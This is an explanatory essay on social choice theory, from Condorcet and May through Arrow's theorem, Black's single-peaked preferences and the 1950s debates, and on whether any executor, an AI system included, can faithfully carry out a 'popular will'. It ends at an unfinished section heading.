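# Social choice theory and the idea of carrying out the people's will

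## The ideal of carrying out the people's will

Social choice theory is the formal study of how a group can turn its members' preferences, votes or judgments into a single decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the field goes back to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in eighteenth-century France, and it took off in the twentieth century with the work of the American economist Kenneth Arrow and others. Much of it concerns voting, so it bears on a familiar account of democratic government in which elections reveal a popular will, meaning what the people as a body want, as distinct from what each person wants, and lawmakers put that will into laws. The executor, meaning whoever carries out a public decision (an official, an agency or, in recent proposals, an AI system), should then carry out the popular will faithfully, without adding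 choices of its own.

Results in social choice theory give reasons to doubt that a group always has a will in this sense. When it has none, even a perfectly obedient executor carries out the choice of whoever set the voting method, the options or the order of the votes.

### Wilson's two sovereigns

*The Study of Administration* (1887), by Woodrow Wilson, a political scientist who later became US president, is an early American statement of how officials should carry out the people's will. Wilson was writing against the spoils system, under which the winning party handed out public offices to its supporters. He wanted trained officials who had passed competitive examinations and whose offices party politicians could not manipulate. Politics would still set their tasks. Elected statesmen, answerable to public opinion, would make policy, and good behaviour for officials would consist in "steady,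 hearty allegiance to the policy of the government they serve".

Wilson looked to Prussia and Napoleonic France for models of efficient administration. In each, a single ruler had shaped the whole administrative system. He thought Americans could copy the methods without adopting the politics. A convinced monarchist might run a public bureau well for his king, and Wilson wanted to serve his own sovereign, the people, just as well.

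Wilson himself described the weak point in this comparison a few pages earlier. A king "will have but one opinion" and puts it into one command, while the people "will have a score of differing opinions" and can agree on nothing simple, so their commands come over years as a series of compromises, each modifying the last. A reformer could once find the sovereign's mind in one man's head, but under popular rule it "has no definite locality" and lies in a voting majority of several million heads. The essay uses the phrase "corporate, popular will" in a sentence denying that any such will could have produced Napoleon's arrangements.

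Wilson saw all this as a practical obstacle. Popular rule slows reform because the reformer has to persuade many people instead of one. He did not ask whether the score of opinions forms a single will, and in his remark about the voting majority he assumed that it does. But an official who wants to serve the people as the monarchist serves the king needs an answer, because that kind of service requires a command to carry out.

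Wilson wrote that the administrator is not and ought not to be "a mere passive instrument". He thought the public should leave the choice of means to the administrator, as a household leaves its cook to manage the ovens. In *The politics-administration dichotomy*, a study of how scholars have read these texts, Patrick Overeem (2010) argues against revisionists that Wilson did want to keep politics and administration apart, but that he drew the line between general plans and special means. Overeem also reports that the essay drew little comment before the 1950s, so it is better evidence of how a thoughtful supporter saw the ideal than of how American officials came to hold it.

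### Goodnow's division

Frank Goodnow, a founder of American administrative law, gave the idea a more orderly form. In *Politics and Administration*, Goodnow (1900) held that every government has two basic functions, politics, which expresses the will of the state, and administration, which executes it. The will "must be made up and formulated before political action can be had." As Overeem summarises Goodnow's view, if the two functions conflict, popular government requires the executing authority to give way, because the people can more easily be represented in the body that expresses the will.

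Goodnow derived the division from an analogy between the state and a human being, and his argument depends heavily on it. Unlike a person, an electorate has millions of minds, and some method has to combine them before there is a will to execute. Goodnow assigned this task to politics. Social choice theorists later asked whether it can always produce one definite will.

Like Wilson, Goodnow expected officials to do more than obey. He held that the executing authority usually also expresses the will of the state "in its details", within the general principles that the legislature lays down. He described a system in which officials have almost no discretion, but said no government could run on it in pure form, because no legislature could exercise enough control and anarchy would follow. The ideal of an executor who adds nothing is therefore stricter than anything either man proposed.

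### The transmission belt and its four assumptions

In American law, the stricter ideal is called the "transmission belt". *Presidential Administration* (2001), which Elena Kagan wrote as a law professor before she joined the US Supreme Court, takes the phrase from a 1975 article by Richard Stewart. In the standard history that Kagan retells, Congress at first legislated precisely, and agencies merely carried out its directives. The Interstate Commerce Act, passed in the same year that Wilson's essay appeared, largely fitted this pattern, with detailed and limited grants of power.

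From the early twentieth century, Congress wrote many statutes that left major policy questions to agencies, sometimes because it knew too little, sometimes to pass on a politically awkward decision, and sometimes because its members could not agree on specifics. The last reason matters for the ideal of carrying out the people's will because, if lawmakers never reached a joint decision on the details, even a willing agency has no such decision to carry out.

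Kagan treats the belt as a description that stopped being accurate decades ago. It survives as a standard for judging whether administration is democratic. Katharine Jackson (2024), in *Administration as Democratic Trustee Representation*, who rejects the standard as resting on fictions, breaks it into four assumptions:

1. The people have a will.
2. Their representatives take it up.
3. The laws record it accurately.
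4. Officials apply it unchanged.

Each assumption depends on the ones before it, so later steps cannot repair an early failure. If a statute misstates what the people wanted, an official who applies it to the letter does not correct the error.

Lawyers have argued mostly about how much discretion officials have and how courts or legislators can limit it. Social choice theory bears mainly on the assumption that the people have a will at all. It also bears on what representatives and laws can convey wherever lawmakers must combine their votes, because legislators also want different things. It helps little in deciding whether a particular agency has followed its statute.

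### Existence, discovery and obedience

People often conflate three questions when they argue about whether a government follows the popular will. The first is whether such a will exists, the second is whether anyone can find out what it is, and the third is whether the government obeys it.

With Wilson's king, it is easy to distinguish between failing to discover his will, failing to obey it, and his having no will to carry out. Suppose a minister must decide whether to sign a peace treaty. If the king has decided but his letter is lost on the road, the minister faces a problem of discovery. If the letter arrives and the minister ignores it, the failure is one of obedience. But if the king has not made up his mind, there is nothing to discover or obey, and a minister who signs "in the king's name" has made the choice himself, however loyal he is.

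The same three situations arise with a people, though they are harder to tell apart. If two wordings of the same poll question get different answers, the pollster may have measured a settled opinion badly, or there may have been no settled opinion to measure. Low turnout makes it harder to discover what citizens want, but it does not show that they want nothing. An agency that bends a statute to suit its own preferences has disobeyed the lawmakers, whatever the people think.

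Even if an agency applied every instruction exactly as intended, the instructions might not match anything the people wanted, and the people, as a body, might not want any one thing. A complete and honest record of what each person wants would not resolve this, because it describes only individuals, and someone would still have to derive a statement about the group from it.

Social choice theorists usually assume, for the sake of argument, that everyone's preferences are clear and known, and ask whether a group preference follows from them. Their doubt that one does would therefore remain even if the common complaints about ignorant voters and unreliable polls were resolved.

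### Rankings, profiles and rules

Suppose a town has money for a clinic, a bridge or a park, but only one of them. In social choice theory, a resident's preference ranking lists the three from best to worst, with ties allowed. It doesn't record how strongly the resident feels, so someone who loves the clinic and someone who barely favours it may submit the same ranking.

In *Complexities of Majority Voting*, an introduction for students, Nicholas Miller (2015) states the two usual requirements on such a ranking. It must be complete, which means that for any two projects, the resident either ranks one higher or ranks them equally. It must also be transitive, which means that a resident who ranks the clinic at least as high as the bridge, and the bridge at least as high as the park, also ranks the clinic at least as high as the park.

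A preference profile is the full list of every person's ranking. An aggregation rule is any method that turns a profile into a group ranking or a group choice. This definition is deliberately wide enough to include both majority voting and dictatorship, in which the group's decision always matches that of one fixed person. Returning officers count ballots, which may differ from preferences if people vote tactically. For now, we can safely assume, as Miller mostly does, that everyone votes sincerely.

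### Why two options cause no trouble

If the town chooses only between the clinic and the bridge, simple majority rule selects the project that more people prefer, and equal numbers produce a tie. Many other rules are possible. With three voters who each pick one of the two projects, there are eight possible profiles. A rule assigns each profile a win for the clinic, a win for the bridge or a tie, so there are 3 to the power of 8, or 6,561, possible rules.

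In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that only one of them meets four modest conditions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states them:

- *Universal domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible profile.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which voter cast which vote.
- *Neutrality*: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- *Positive responsiveness*: if some voters move towards an option that was winning or tied, and nobody else moves, that option wins.

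The one rule is majority rule, and the result holds for any number of voters.

The three-voter case shows how the proof works. Suppose a rule meets the conditions but the clinic does not win with two votes to one. The result must then be a tie or a win for the bridge. By neutrality and anonymity, the clinic must therefore tie or win when it has only one of the three votes. If one voter then switches to the clinic, positive responsiveness requires the clinic to win. But the clinic now has two votes to one, which contradicts the assumption, so no such rule exists. The clinic must therefore win with two votes, and also with three, and by neutrality the same holds for the bridge.

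Two options are also easy for a simpler reason. Each person's ranking consists of one comparison, and so does the group's, so the group has no second comparison that could conflict with the first. Methods that can disagree when there are more options also agree when there are two. Counting first choices, or awarding points for each place in a voter's ranking, picks the same winner as a majority vote. If the town tells an executor to build whichever of the two projects most residents prefer, the executor has a definite instruction unless there is a tie, and the instruction does not depend on which of these methods the clerk used.

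A group can still choose a voting rule that doesn't meet all of May's conditions. Requiring a two-thirds vote for change gives up neutrality because it favours the status quo, but a constitution may have good reason to require it. Shareholders' meetings give up anonymity by weighting votes. Miller points out that even breaking a tie gives up neutrality if the status quo prevails, or anonymity if the chair has a casting vote.

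The reassurance is also limited to a single question with two answers. Miller gives an example with five voters and three yes-or-no proposals. One party promises to adopt all three and the other promises to reject them all. Each voter supports the party that agrees with them on more proposals.

| Voter | Proposal X | Proposal Y | Proposal Z | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Party of adoption |
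| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Party of adoption |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Party of rejection |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | Party of rejection |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | Party of rejection |
| Result | Yes, 3 to 2 | Yes, 3 to 2 | Yes, 3 to 2 | Rejection, 3 to 2 |

A party can win an election while opposing a set of proposals that each have majority support. Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox. An official who faithfully carried out the winning party's manifesto would then go against a majority on each proposal.

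The example is invented and shows only that such a result is possible. It still weakens the assumption that representatives take up the popular will, because the result occurs even though nobody lies, makes a mistake or disobeys. Separate referendums would recover the majority's answer to each proposal, but voters 3, 4 and 5, who are themselves a majority, would then each lose on two of the three proposals. Miller attributes this to "the majority" being a different set of people on each proposal.

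Each proposal in the table, taken alone, has a clear majority answer, but the town's original choice among a clinic, a bridge and a park is a single question with three possible answers. Majority voting splits it into three contests: clinic against bridge, bridge against park, and clinic against park. Without ties, each contest has a winner, but May's conditions don't guarantee that the three results form a single ranking.

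## Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem, 1785 to 1951

When people vote on three options two at a time, the majority results do not always form a ranking. Condorcet published this discovery in 1785, in a book about how juries, assemblies and electorates could reach correct decisions. He started from a fault in ordinary elections. Each voter names only one candidate, so nobody learns how that voter ranks the others.

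In *The French Connection*, Barnett translates an example from Condorcet's book in which 60 voters choose among three candidates. A gets 23 votes, B gets 19 and C gets 18, so A wins with the most votes. But all of A's supporters rank C above B, all of B's rank C above A, and 16 of C's 18 rank B above A. In one-to-one votes, C would beat A by 37 to 23 and B by 41 to 19, and B would beat A by 35 to 25. C has the fewest first choices but is the Condorcet winner, the modern name for an option that beats every other in a one-to-one majority vote. Condorcet therefore wanted voters to rank all the candidates, so that every pair could be compared.

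He then kept the first choices and changed the rankings below them. Suppose A's 23 supporters all rank B above C, 17 of B's 19 rank C above A, and 10 of C's 18 rank A above B. Then A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. Each candidate loses to one of the others, so there is no Condorcet winner. Social choice theorists call this pattern a majority cycle.

Condorcet proposed a remedy, which Barnett also translates. The clerk accepts the largest majorities first and disregards the smallest if it contradicts them. B's win over C and C's win over A stand, A's win over B is dropped, and B is elected, although 33 of the 60 voters prefer A to B. Condorcet could defend this because he treated votes as judgments about which candidate was really best, and thought a smaller majority more likely to be wrong. Someone who treats votes as wishes cannot use this defence,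 since the 33 voters are not mistaken about what they want. Condorcet was also unenthusiastic about the idea of a popular will. He wrote that people agreed to regard the majority's decision as "the common will of all" for the sake of peace, because authority had to lie where the force was.

Later writers forgot his work and rediscovered it more than once, as McLean (2019) traces in *Precursors to Public Choice*. The rediscoveries that lasted came in the 1940s from Arrow and another economist, Duncan Black.

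### Three options for school aid

In a footnote to *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow gave a political example. Recent US Congresses had considered three options: no federal aid to schools (N), aid to public schools only (P), and aid to both public and parochial (church-run) schools (B). Arrow thought the handling of these proposals showed the cycle "in a pure form", but he gave no vote counts. Political scientists later argued over whether a 1956 House vote on school aid was a real instance. The blocs below are invented.

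| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | N | P | B |
| 33 | P | B | N |
| 32 | B | N | P |

Each ranking makes sense for the people who hold it. The 35 want as little federal spending on schools as possible. The 33 care most about public schools and would rather share the money with parochial schools than get none. The 32 want help for parochial schools and would rather have no programme than one that excludes them.

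N beats P by 67 to 33, because the groups of 35 and 32 both rank N above P. P beats B by 68 to 32, and B beats N by 65 to 35. These large majorities form a cycle.

Legislatures often choose among three options by voting first between two of them and then between the winner and the third. If majority preferences form a cycle and everyone votes sincerely, each of the three possible orders produces a different winner.

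| First vote | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| N beats P, 67 to 33 | B beats N, 65 to 35 | Aid to both kinds of school |
| P beats B, 68 to 32 | N beats P, 67 to 33 | No aid |
| B beats N, 65 to 35 | P beats B, 68 to 32 | Aid to public schools only |

In a three-way cycle, whichever option the chair holds back until the last round wins. Each option beats one rival and loses to the other, so the winner of the first vote has already met the rival it can beat and will lose to the one that remains. A customary voting order still favors the option held until last. Under what Grofman, in *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority*, calls standard amendment procedure, members usually vote on proposals in the reverse of the order in which they were moved, so the earliest proposal wins in a three-way cycle.

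The resulting statute gives an agency a clear instruction that it can follow exactly. But the same 100 voters, with the same opinions, would have produced a different statute if the chair had put the questions in a different order. Whatever the agency carries out, there is another option that at least 65 of them prefer. Everyone's ranking is known, unlike in the earlier example, where the king's letter was lost on the road. If the popular will is the option that a majority prefers to each alternative, these voters have no popular will.

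### Arrow's five conditions

The obvious response to majority cycles is to replace majority voting with a better method. Condorcet, Borda and their successors had studied particular methods one by one. Arrow instead listed the properties that any acceptable method should have and asked which methods had them all. He began from a contrast much like Wilson's between the king and the people. In an ideal dictatorship, Arrow wrote, "there is but one will involved in choice", and that will can be as consistent as any individual's. He asked whether a choice combining many wills could be equally consistent.

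Let X be a set of at least three options, and number the people from 1 to n. Write x ≽ᵢ y if person i ranks x at least as high as y, and x ≻ᵢ y if person i ranks x strictly higher. Without the subscript, the same signs stand for the group ranking that an aggregation rule f derives from a profile. The conditions in their modern form, which follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), are these:

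- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result whatever rankings people hold. In symbols, f(≽₁, …, ≽ₙ) exists for every list of n complete and transitive rankings of X.
- *Complete and transitive group ranking*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. For all x, y and z, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x (or both), and if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.
- *Pareto condition*: if everyone ranks one option strictly above another, so does the group. If x ≻ᵢ y for every i, then x ≻ y.
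- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. Take any two profiles, the second marked with a dash. If for every i, x ≽ᵢ y exactly when x ≽′ᵢ y, and y ≽ᵢ x exactly when y ≽′ᵢ x, then x ≽ y exactly when x ≽′ y, and y ≽ x exactly when y ≽′ x.
- *Non-dictatorship*: nobody's strict preferences always prevail. There is no person i such that, in every profile and for all x and y, x ≻ᵢ y implies x ≻ y.

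Arrow's theorem is that no aggregation rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of people.

The domain condition requires a rule to give an acceptable ranking for every possible profile, and there are many even in small cases. One person can rank three options in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so three people can produce 13 × 13 × 13, or 2,197, profiles.

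In 1950 Arrow used two conditions in place of the Pareto condition in the modern list. One was that an option must not fall in the group ranking because it has risen in individual rankings. The other was that no comparison may be fixed in advance regardless of what people want. Together with independence, these imply the Pareto condition. Arrow adopted the simpler Pareto version in the 1963 edition of his book *Social Choice and Individual Values*, first published in 1951.

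### Why no rule meets them

The proof shows that any rule that meets the first four conditions must have a dictator. It uses the idea of a decisive bloc of voters. A bloc is decisive for x over y if the group ranking puts x above y whenever every member of the bloc does, whatever everyone else prefers.

**Power over one pair extends to all pairs.** Suppose a bloc gets x above y in the group ranking when all its members want this and everyone else wants the reverse. Now suppose there is a third option, z. The members rank x first, y second and z third, and everyone else ranks y above both x and z. The bloc gets its way on x and y, so x ≻ y. Everyone ranks y above z, so the Pareto condition gives y ≻ z. By transitivity, x ≻ z.

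In this set-up, the outsiders can rank x and z in either order. By independence, the group's ranking of x and z depends only on how individuals rank those two. The bloc is therefore decisive for x over z, even if everyone else prefers z. A similar argument, in which the members rank z above x and x above y while everyone else ranks both z and y above x, shows that the bloc is also decisive for z over y. Repeating these steps, replacing one option at a time, shows that it is decisive for every pair, in both directions.

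**A decisive bloc contains a smaller one.** Any decisive bloc with at least two members can be split into two parts. Suppose one part ranks the options N, P, B, the other ranks them P, B, N, and anyone outside the bloc ranks them B, N, P. These are the three school-aid rankings, although the sizes of the parts no longer matter.

The whole bloc ranks P above B, so P ≻ B. The group ranking is complete, so it must also place N somewhere in relation to P, and there are two possibilities:

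- If P ≻ N, the part with the ranking P, B, N has prevailed against everyone else, because nobody else ranks P above N.
- If N ≽ P, then P ≻ B and transitivity give N ≻ B. The part with the ranking N, P, B has prevailed alone, because nobody else ranks N above B.

Either way, a smaller bloc has won on one pair with everyone else opposed. Independence implies that it would win on that pair in any profile with the same division of opinion on the pair, so by the previous step it is decisive for every pair.

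The Pareto condition makes the whole population a decisive bloc. That bloc contains a smaller decisive bloc, which contains a still smaller one, and so on. Because the number of people is finite, the process ends with a single person who is decisive for every pair, and so is a dictator. Therefore, no rule can meet both the first four conditions and non-dictatorship.

Majority rule shows why the argument depends on transitivity. Under majority rule, any 51 voters out of 100 are decisive, but nobody is a dictator. The shrinking stops because majority rule can rank N above P, P above B and B above N all at once, so neither part of a bloc has to prevail alone.

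Arrow's 1950 proof used only two people. He showed that if one of them ever prevailed over the other on a pair of options, that person would prevail on every pair. To avoid a dictator, the group must therefore be indifferent whenever the two disagree. If one ranks the options x, y, z and the other ranks them z, x, y, both put x above y, so the group does too. They disagree about y and z and about x and z, so the group must rank each of those pairs as tied. But if x is above y and y is tied with z, x must be above z, which contradicts the tie between x and z.

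### The conditions as demands on a popular will

Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, separates the theorem, a statement about abstract relations, from its applications. In one, the aggregation rule is a voting system that turns ballots into a result. In another, it is a definition of the popular will that derives what the people want from what each person wants. The two are easy to confuse because they have the same mathematical form. But a person can think an election was fair and its winner entitled to office without believing that the people, as a body, preferred that winner.

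The second application matters more for faithful execution. A legislature can always adopt some procedure that produces a statute, which an official can then follow. But to say that the official is also carrying out the people's will, we need an account of what that will is. The table restates Arrow's conditions as requirements for such an account. Its last column adapts and extends examples from lecture notes by Starr and Kravitz (2009), in *Salvaging Majority Rule*.

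| Condition | Demand on a definition of what the people want | A definition that fails only this demand |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | It gives an answer whatever individuals want | Majority preference, with no answer when there is a cycle |
| Complete and transitive ranking | It compares every pair of options, and the comparisons fit together | Majority preference, cycles included |
| Pareto condition | If every person wants x more than y, the people want x more than y | A fixed ranking written into the constitution |
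| Independence | Whether the people prefer x to y depends only on how each person ranks x and y | The Borda count |
| Non-dictatorship | What the people want is not, by definition, what one particular person wants | The king's ranking |

Two of these demands are hard to give up, because a definition that equates the people's will with the king's wishes, or with a list in an old document, has little to do with the people. Independence is easier to question, and the usual alternative is the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking. With two points for a first choice, one for a second and none for a third, the school-aid voters give N 102 points, P 101 and B 97. The Borda count thus replaces the cycle with a ranking that puts no aid first.

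The ranking is fragile, however. Suppose six of the 35 opponents of aid come to think that helping only public schools would be worse than helping both kinds. They still put N first, but now rank B second and P third. The scores become 102 for N, 103 for B and 95 for P, so aid to both kinds of school wins. Nobody has changed their mind about whether N is better than B, yet the people's supposed will on that question has reversed because six voters changed their view of P.

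Arrow regarded this kind of dependence as a defect. He imagined a candidate who dies after voters have handed in their rankings, and thought the choice among the survivors should not depend on where voters had ranked the dead candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the example fits the independence condition poorly, because a death changes which candidates are available, while the condition concerns changes in people's preferences.

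It also reports a deeper objection from the political scientist Gerry Mackie. In the US presidential election of 2000, independence would require the people's ranking of George W. Bush and Al Gore not to depend on how voters ranked Ralph Nader. Nader was on the ballot and was not irrelevant in the ordinary sense. Someone who thinks that rankings of a third candidate help show how voters see the other two has a reason to reject the condition. But that person then has to accept reversals like the one over school aid and explain why the Borda count's scale of points, rather than another, measures what the people want.

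### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem rules out a method that works for every profile, but it does not show that every profile produces a cycle. If two of three voters share the same ranking, majority rule returns that ranking. Arrow said of majority voting that "the paradox need not occur", but that some combinations of preferences bring it about. Researchers have since tried to measure how often real electorates have cyclical preferences, which the theorem does not address.

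Arrow's theorem does not imply that some actual person secretly rules. It concerns rules that meet the other four conditions, and the methods legislatures use avoid a dictator by violating one of them. Even a dictator in Arrow's sense need not have any power, because the definition requires only that the group ranking always agree with that person's strict preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, a conformist on a committee of three who adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest to him. Under ordinary majority voting, Zelig and that person always form a majority, so he meets the definition of a dictator although he leads nobody. The example depends on excluding profiles in which Zelig's preferences differ from those of both colleagues. With an unrestricted domain, a dictator's preferences must prevail even when everyone else wants the opposite,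 which is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word.

The theorem also applies only to rules that are based on rankings. Arrow excluded information about how strongly people feel because he saw no meaningful way to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's. A definition of the popular will that made such comparisons would fall outside his result, but it would need a defensible scale for making them.

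### Black's escape

Two years before Arrow's article, Black found that majority rule works well for a large class of profiles, those with single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be arranged on a line so that each person likes an option less the further it lies, in either direction, from their favourite. People can disagree completely about which option is best as long as they agree on the order of the options along the line.

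According to Vlek's *Duncan Black* (2009), Black's paper uses the legal school-leaving age as an example. Suppose the five members of a committee favour 14, 15, 16, 17 and 18. In a vote between 16 and 15, the members who favour 16, 17 and 18 choose 16. It also beats 17, with the votes of those who favour 14, 15 and 16. The median voter's favourite beats every alternative.

Black's proof works the same way for any odd number of voters, n. When their favourites are lined up in order, the middle one is number (n + 1)/2. Every voter whose favourite is this option or lies to its right prefers it to any option on its left. There are at least (n + 1)/2 such voters, which is a majority. The same argument with the sides reversed shows that it beats any option to its right. The proof doesn't depend on how steeply a voter's liking falls away from their favourite.

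With an odd number of voters, the majority comparisons among all the other options also form a transitive ranking. Majority rule then meets every one of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain, provided that no one is the median voter in every possible profile. With an even number of voters, ties can make the comparisons intransitive. If one voter ranks C, A, B and another ranks B, C, A, then A ties with B and B ties with C, yet both voters prefer C to A.

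The school-aid preferences are not single-peaked, however the three options are arranged on a line. If they were, each voter would like an option less the farther it was from their favourite, so nobody would rank the middle option last. But the 33 put N last, the 32 put P last and the 35 put B last, so no option can be in the middle. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, makes the same observation about the standard three-voter cycle.

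The natural way to order the options would be from no aid, through aid to public schools, to aid for both. Only the 32 supporters of parochial schools don't fit this order, because they prefer either end to the middle. If they ranked P second instead of last, P would beat N by 65 to 35 and B by 68 to 32. P would then be a Condorcet winner, meaning it would beat every other option one-on-one, so it would also win a two-stage vote in any order. The agency would receive the same instruction whoever arranged the agenda.

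This result helps a defender of the popular will, though it is weaker than a shared will. Four of the five committee members wanted a leaving age other than 16, but no majority of the committee would exchange 16 for any other single age.

It also depends on the question having one dimension. School aid has at least two: how much Washington should spend and whether church schools should receive any of it. The 32 ranked the options mainly by the second. Black wrote that when preferences are not single-peaked, there may be no motion that can beat all the others, and that "this is by no means exceptional".

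Economists later recovered part of his result for questions with several dimensions by requiring more than a simple majority. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, found conditions under which no alternative can win 64 per cent of the vote against the mean voter's favourite. A 64 per cent threshold would not settle the invented school-aid vote, because each of the three options loses to another by at least 65 to 35.

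### Arrow on sovereignty and rationality

Near the end of the 1950 article, Arrow stated his result in political terms. If people's values can take a wide range of forms, he wrote, "the doctrine of voters' sovereignty is incompatible with that of collective rationality". He used "voters' sovereignty" to mean that the group's ranking responds to what individuals want and that nothing else fixes it in advance. Collective rationality, in his sense, requires the group's choices to follow from a single complete and transitive ranking, as a rational person's would.

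The "if" at the start of that sentence makes Arrow's conclusion conditional. He did not conclude that voters cannot be sovereign, or that groups are always irrational. He called his conditions value judgments that others could question, and said which of them he would relax. He kept the ban on comparing strengths of feeling and the demand for a consistent ranking, but gave up the requirement that a method work for a wide range of preferences. He argued that a social optimum can exist only if people share norms similar enough to rule out the troublesome profiles. His solution is of the same general kind as Black's, because both rely on agreement that exists among voters before the votes are counted.

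Under that answer, whether a popular will exists depends on facts about a particular people at a particular time. An executor could not assume that one exists for every public decision. It would have to know, or take on trust, that the voters' preferences on that question were sufficiently alike.

Arrow conceded in a footnote that one could dispute his assumption that a group's choices should be rational in the way an individual's are. But the consequences of dropping it seemed to him so radical that he thought it worthwhile to see first what followed from keeping it.

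## Does a group need a consistent will? The dispute of 1952 to 1972

Arrow had admitted that readers might question his demand that a group's choices be consistent in the way one person's are, and economists did so within a year of his book. If they were right, a majority cycle was no reason for worry, and an official who received opposite instructions in successive years did not need to explain the change.

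### A decision is not a judgment

In a 1952 review of Arrow's book, the British economist Ian Little argued that Arrow had conflated judgments of social welfare with decision procedures. A judgment of social welfare is somebody's opinion that one state of society is better than another. A decision procedure takes many such opinions and determines what the group will do. Little saw no reason to call the output of a procedure a value judgment. For example, a resident who voted for the bridge can accept that the town will build the clinic and still think the bridge was the better project. Saito retraces the exchange in *Arrow's Social Ordering as Moral Obligation*.

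Arrow conceded the wording in the 1963 edition, where he called the distinction "well taken" and agreed that he was studying a decision process. But he added that such a process was a proper way to make sense of social welfare, and that he regarded social values "as meaning nothing more than social choice". If the people's values are whatever the procedure yields, someone who wants to carry out the people's will cannot ask whether the procedure got those values right. In the school-aid cycle, the chair would have helped to choose the people's values by choosing the order of the votes.

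Little also objected to independence, the condition that links group rankings across different profiles. If tastes changed, he wrote, there would be "a new world and a new order", and the new order need not resemble the old one. The American economist Paul Samuelson used this argument to defend the social welfare function that he and Abram Bergson had developed. Their function ranked states of society according to some ethical view and had to respect unanimous preferences. Samuelson said the function needed only one preference profile, which could be any profile.

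Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, think Samuelson misdescribed his own position. In their view, a function that must work for any profile has to cover all of them, and it avoids Arrow's theorem because its ranking under one profile need not be related to its ranking under another. In 1976 several economists tried to rule out this escape from the theorem by proving versions that use a single profile. They replaced independence with neutrality, which requires the group to treat two pairs of options alike if people divide over both in exactly the same way.

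The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what is wrong with that assumption. Suppose one policy would take money from Peter, who is rich, and give it to Paul, who is poor. Another would also take money from Peter and give it to Paul, but with Peter poor and Paul rich. Each man prefers to have more money, so Peter opposes both policies and Paul favors both. Because the preferences are the same, a neutral rule that approves the first transfer must also approve the second.

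So a consistent ranking can exist if it draws on facts other than preferences, such as who is poor. But Bergson and Samuelson's function leaves open which facts count and how much, and Fleurbaey and Mongin call it useless for policy decisions for that reason. Any ethical opinion is admissible, so someone would have to supply one before an official could get a ranking from the function.

### Shifting majorities

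James Buchanan, an American economist, made a more radical objection in a 1954 article. In his lecture notes *Social Choice*, Cohen finds two arguments in the article. The first is that only individuals have preferences, so to speak of a social preference is to treat society as having "an existence apart from that of its individual components". On this view, a cycle doesn't show that society is confused, because society has no mind. The three school-aid majorities are different sets of people.

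*Conflict and Social Agency* (Levi 1982) describes one reply to Buchanan, that groups are sometimes agents whose choices people can fairly call rational or irrational. Morreau replies more modestly that "social preference" is partly a term of art and that Arrow's use of it does not presuppose a group mind. Morreau's reply defends the theorem against Buchanan but gives little support to the idea of a popular will, because an official cannot justify an act as what the people want by pointing to a term of art. Buchanan's first argument damages the ideal of carrying out the people's will more than Arrow's theorem does. Arrow left room for a consistent group preference when opinions are sufficiently alike, but on Buchanan's view no group preference exists even when the town has only two projects to choose from and 90 per cent of residents agree.

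His second argument is that inconsistency does some good. Under a consistent majority, the same people can win every time, whereas shifting coalitions give everyone a turn at winning. Bergson made a similar point in the same year. He granted that "government actions might tend to go around in circles", but thought a minority afraid of exploitation would not mind.

The school-aid example supports his point. Suppose Congress reopens the question every year and adopts whatever beats the policy in force. Policy moves from no aid to aid for both kinds of school, then to aid for public schools only, then back to no aid. Over three years, each bloc gets its first, second and third choices once each. Suppose instead that 51 voters rank no aid first, aid for public schools only second and aid for both last, while the other 49 rank them in the reverse order. Majority preference then forms a consistent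 ranking, but the 49 get their last choice every year, so they would have good reason to prefer the cycle.

Buchanan added that demanding consistency discourages experiment, in which competing policies are "provisionally adopted, tested, and replaced". This part of his argument is weaker, because transitivity only limits what a group may prefer at one time, with one set of opinions. If voters try aid to public schools, dislike the results and change their rankings, the group's ranking can change with them and remain transitive. In a cycle, by contrast, the policy keeps changing even though voters have learned nothing.

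### Bergson's neutral official

Bergson's main complaint was that Arrow had not explained why citizens should accept the group ranking as expressing their own values. But in *On the Concept of Social Welfare* (1954), Bergson also considered a reading that would give the ranking a definite use. On this reading, the economist is advising an ethically neutral public official, who aims to implement the citizens' values rather than his own. Arrow's theorem then concerns the guidance that anyone could give the official.

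Arrow discussed this passage in the 1963 edition. Cohen cites the same edition and likewise describes one reading of the group ranking as a ranking "to be used by officials" when they assess policies. The other reading treats the ranking as the product of an institution, such as an election or a market.

Bergson's official comes closer to the ideal of faithful execution than Wilson's or Goodnow's administrators do. Wilson's administrator chose the means, and Goodnow's filled in the details of the law, but Bergson's official is neutral and contributes no preference of any kind. If we also suppose that he knows every citizen's ranking, then anything that still goes wrong is not the fault of his motives or his information.

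If this official had the 100 school-aid rankings but no statute, he would need a rule for turning them into a policy, and several rules could reasonably be said to implement the citizens' values. The Borda count selects no aid. Choosing the option that the fewest people rank last selects aid to public schools only, which 32 rank last, against 33 for no aid and 35 for aid to both. A two-stage vote that introduces aid to both only in the last round selects aid to both.

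Being neutral does not determine which rule he should use. If he picks one because he likes its result, he is no longer neutral. If a superior chooses the rule, he is carrying out the superior's choice along with the citizens' values. He could ask the citizens to vote on the rule, but if they know what each rule produces, they will rank the rules by their results, and the vote on rules will contain the same cycle as the vote on schools.

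He has difficulty only in cases like this one. With two options, or with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, he can follow the majority.

### Arrow's reply about the path

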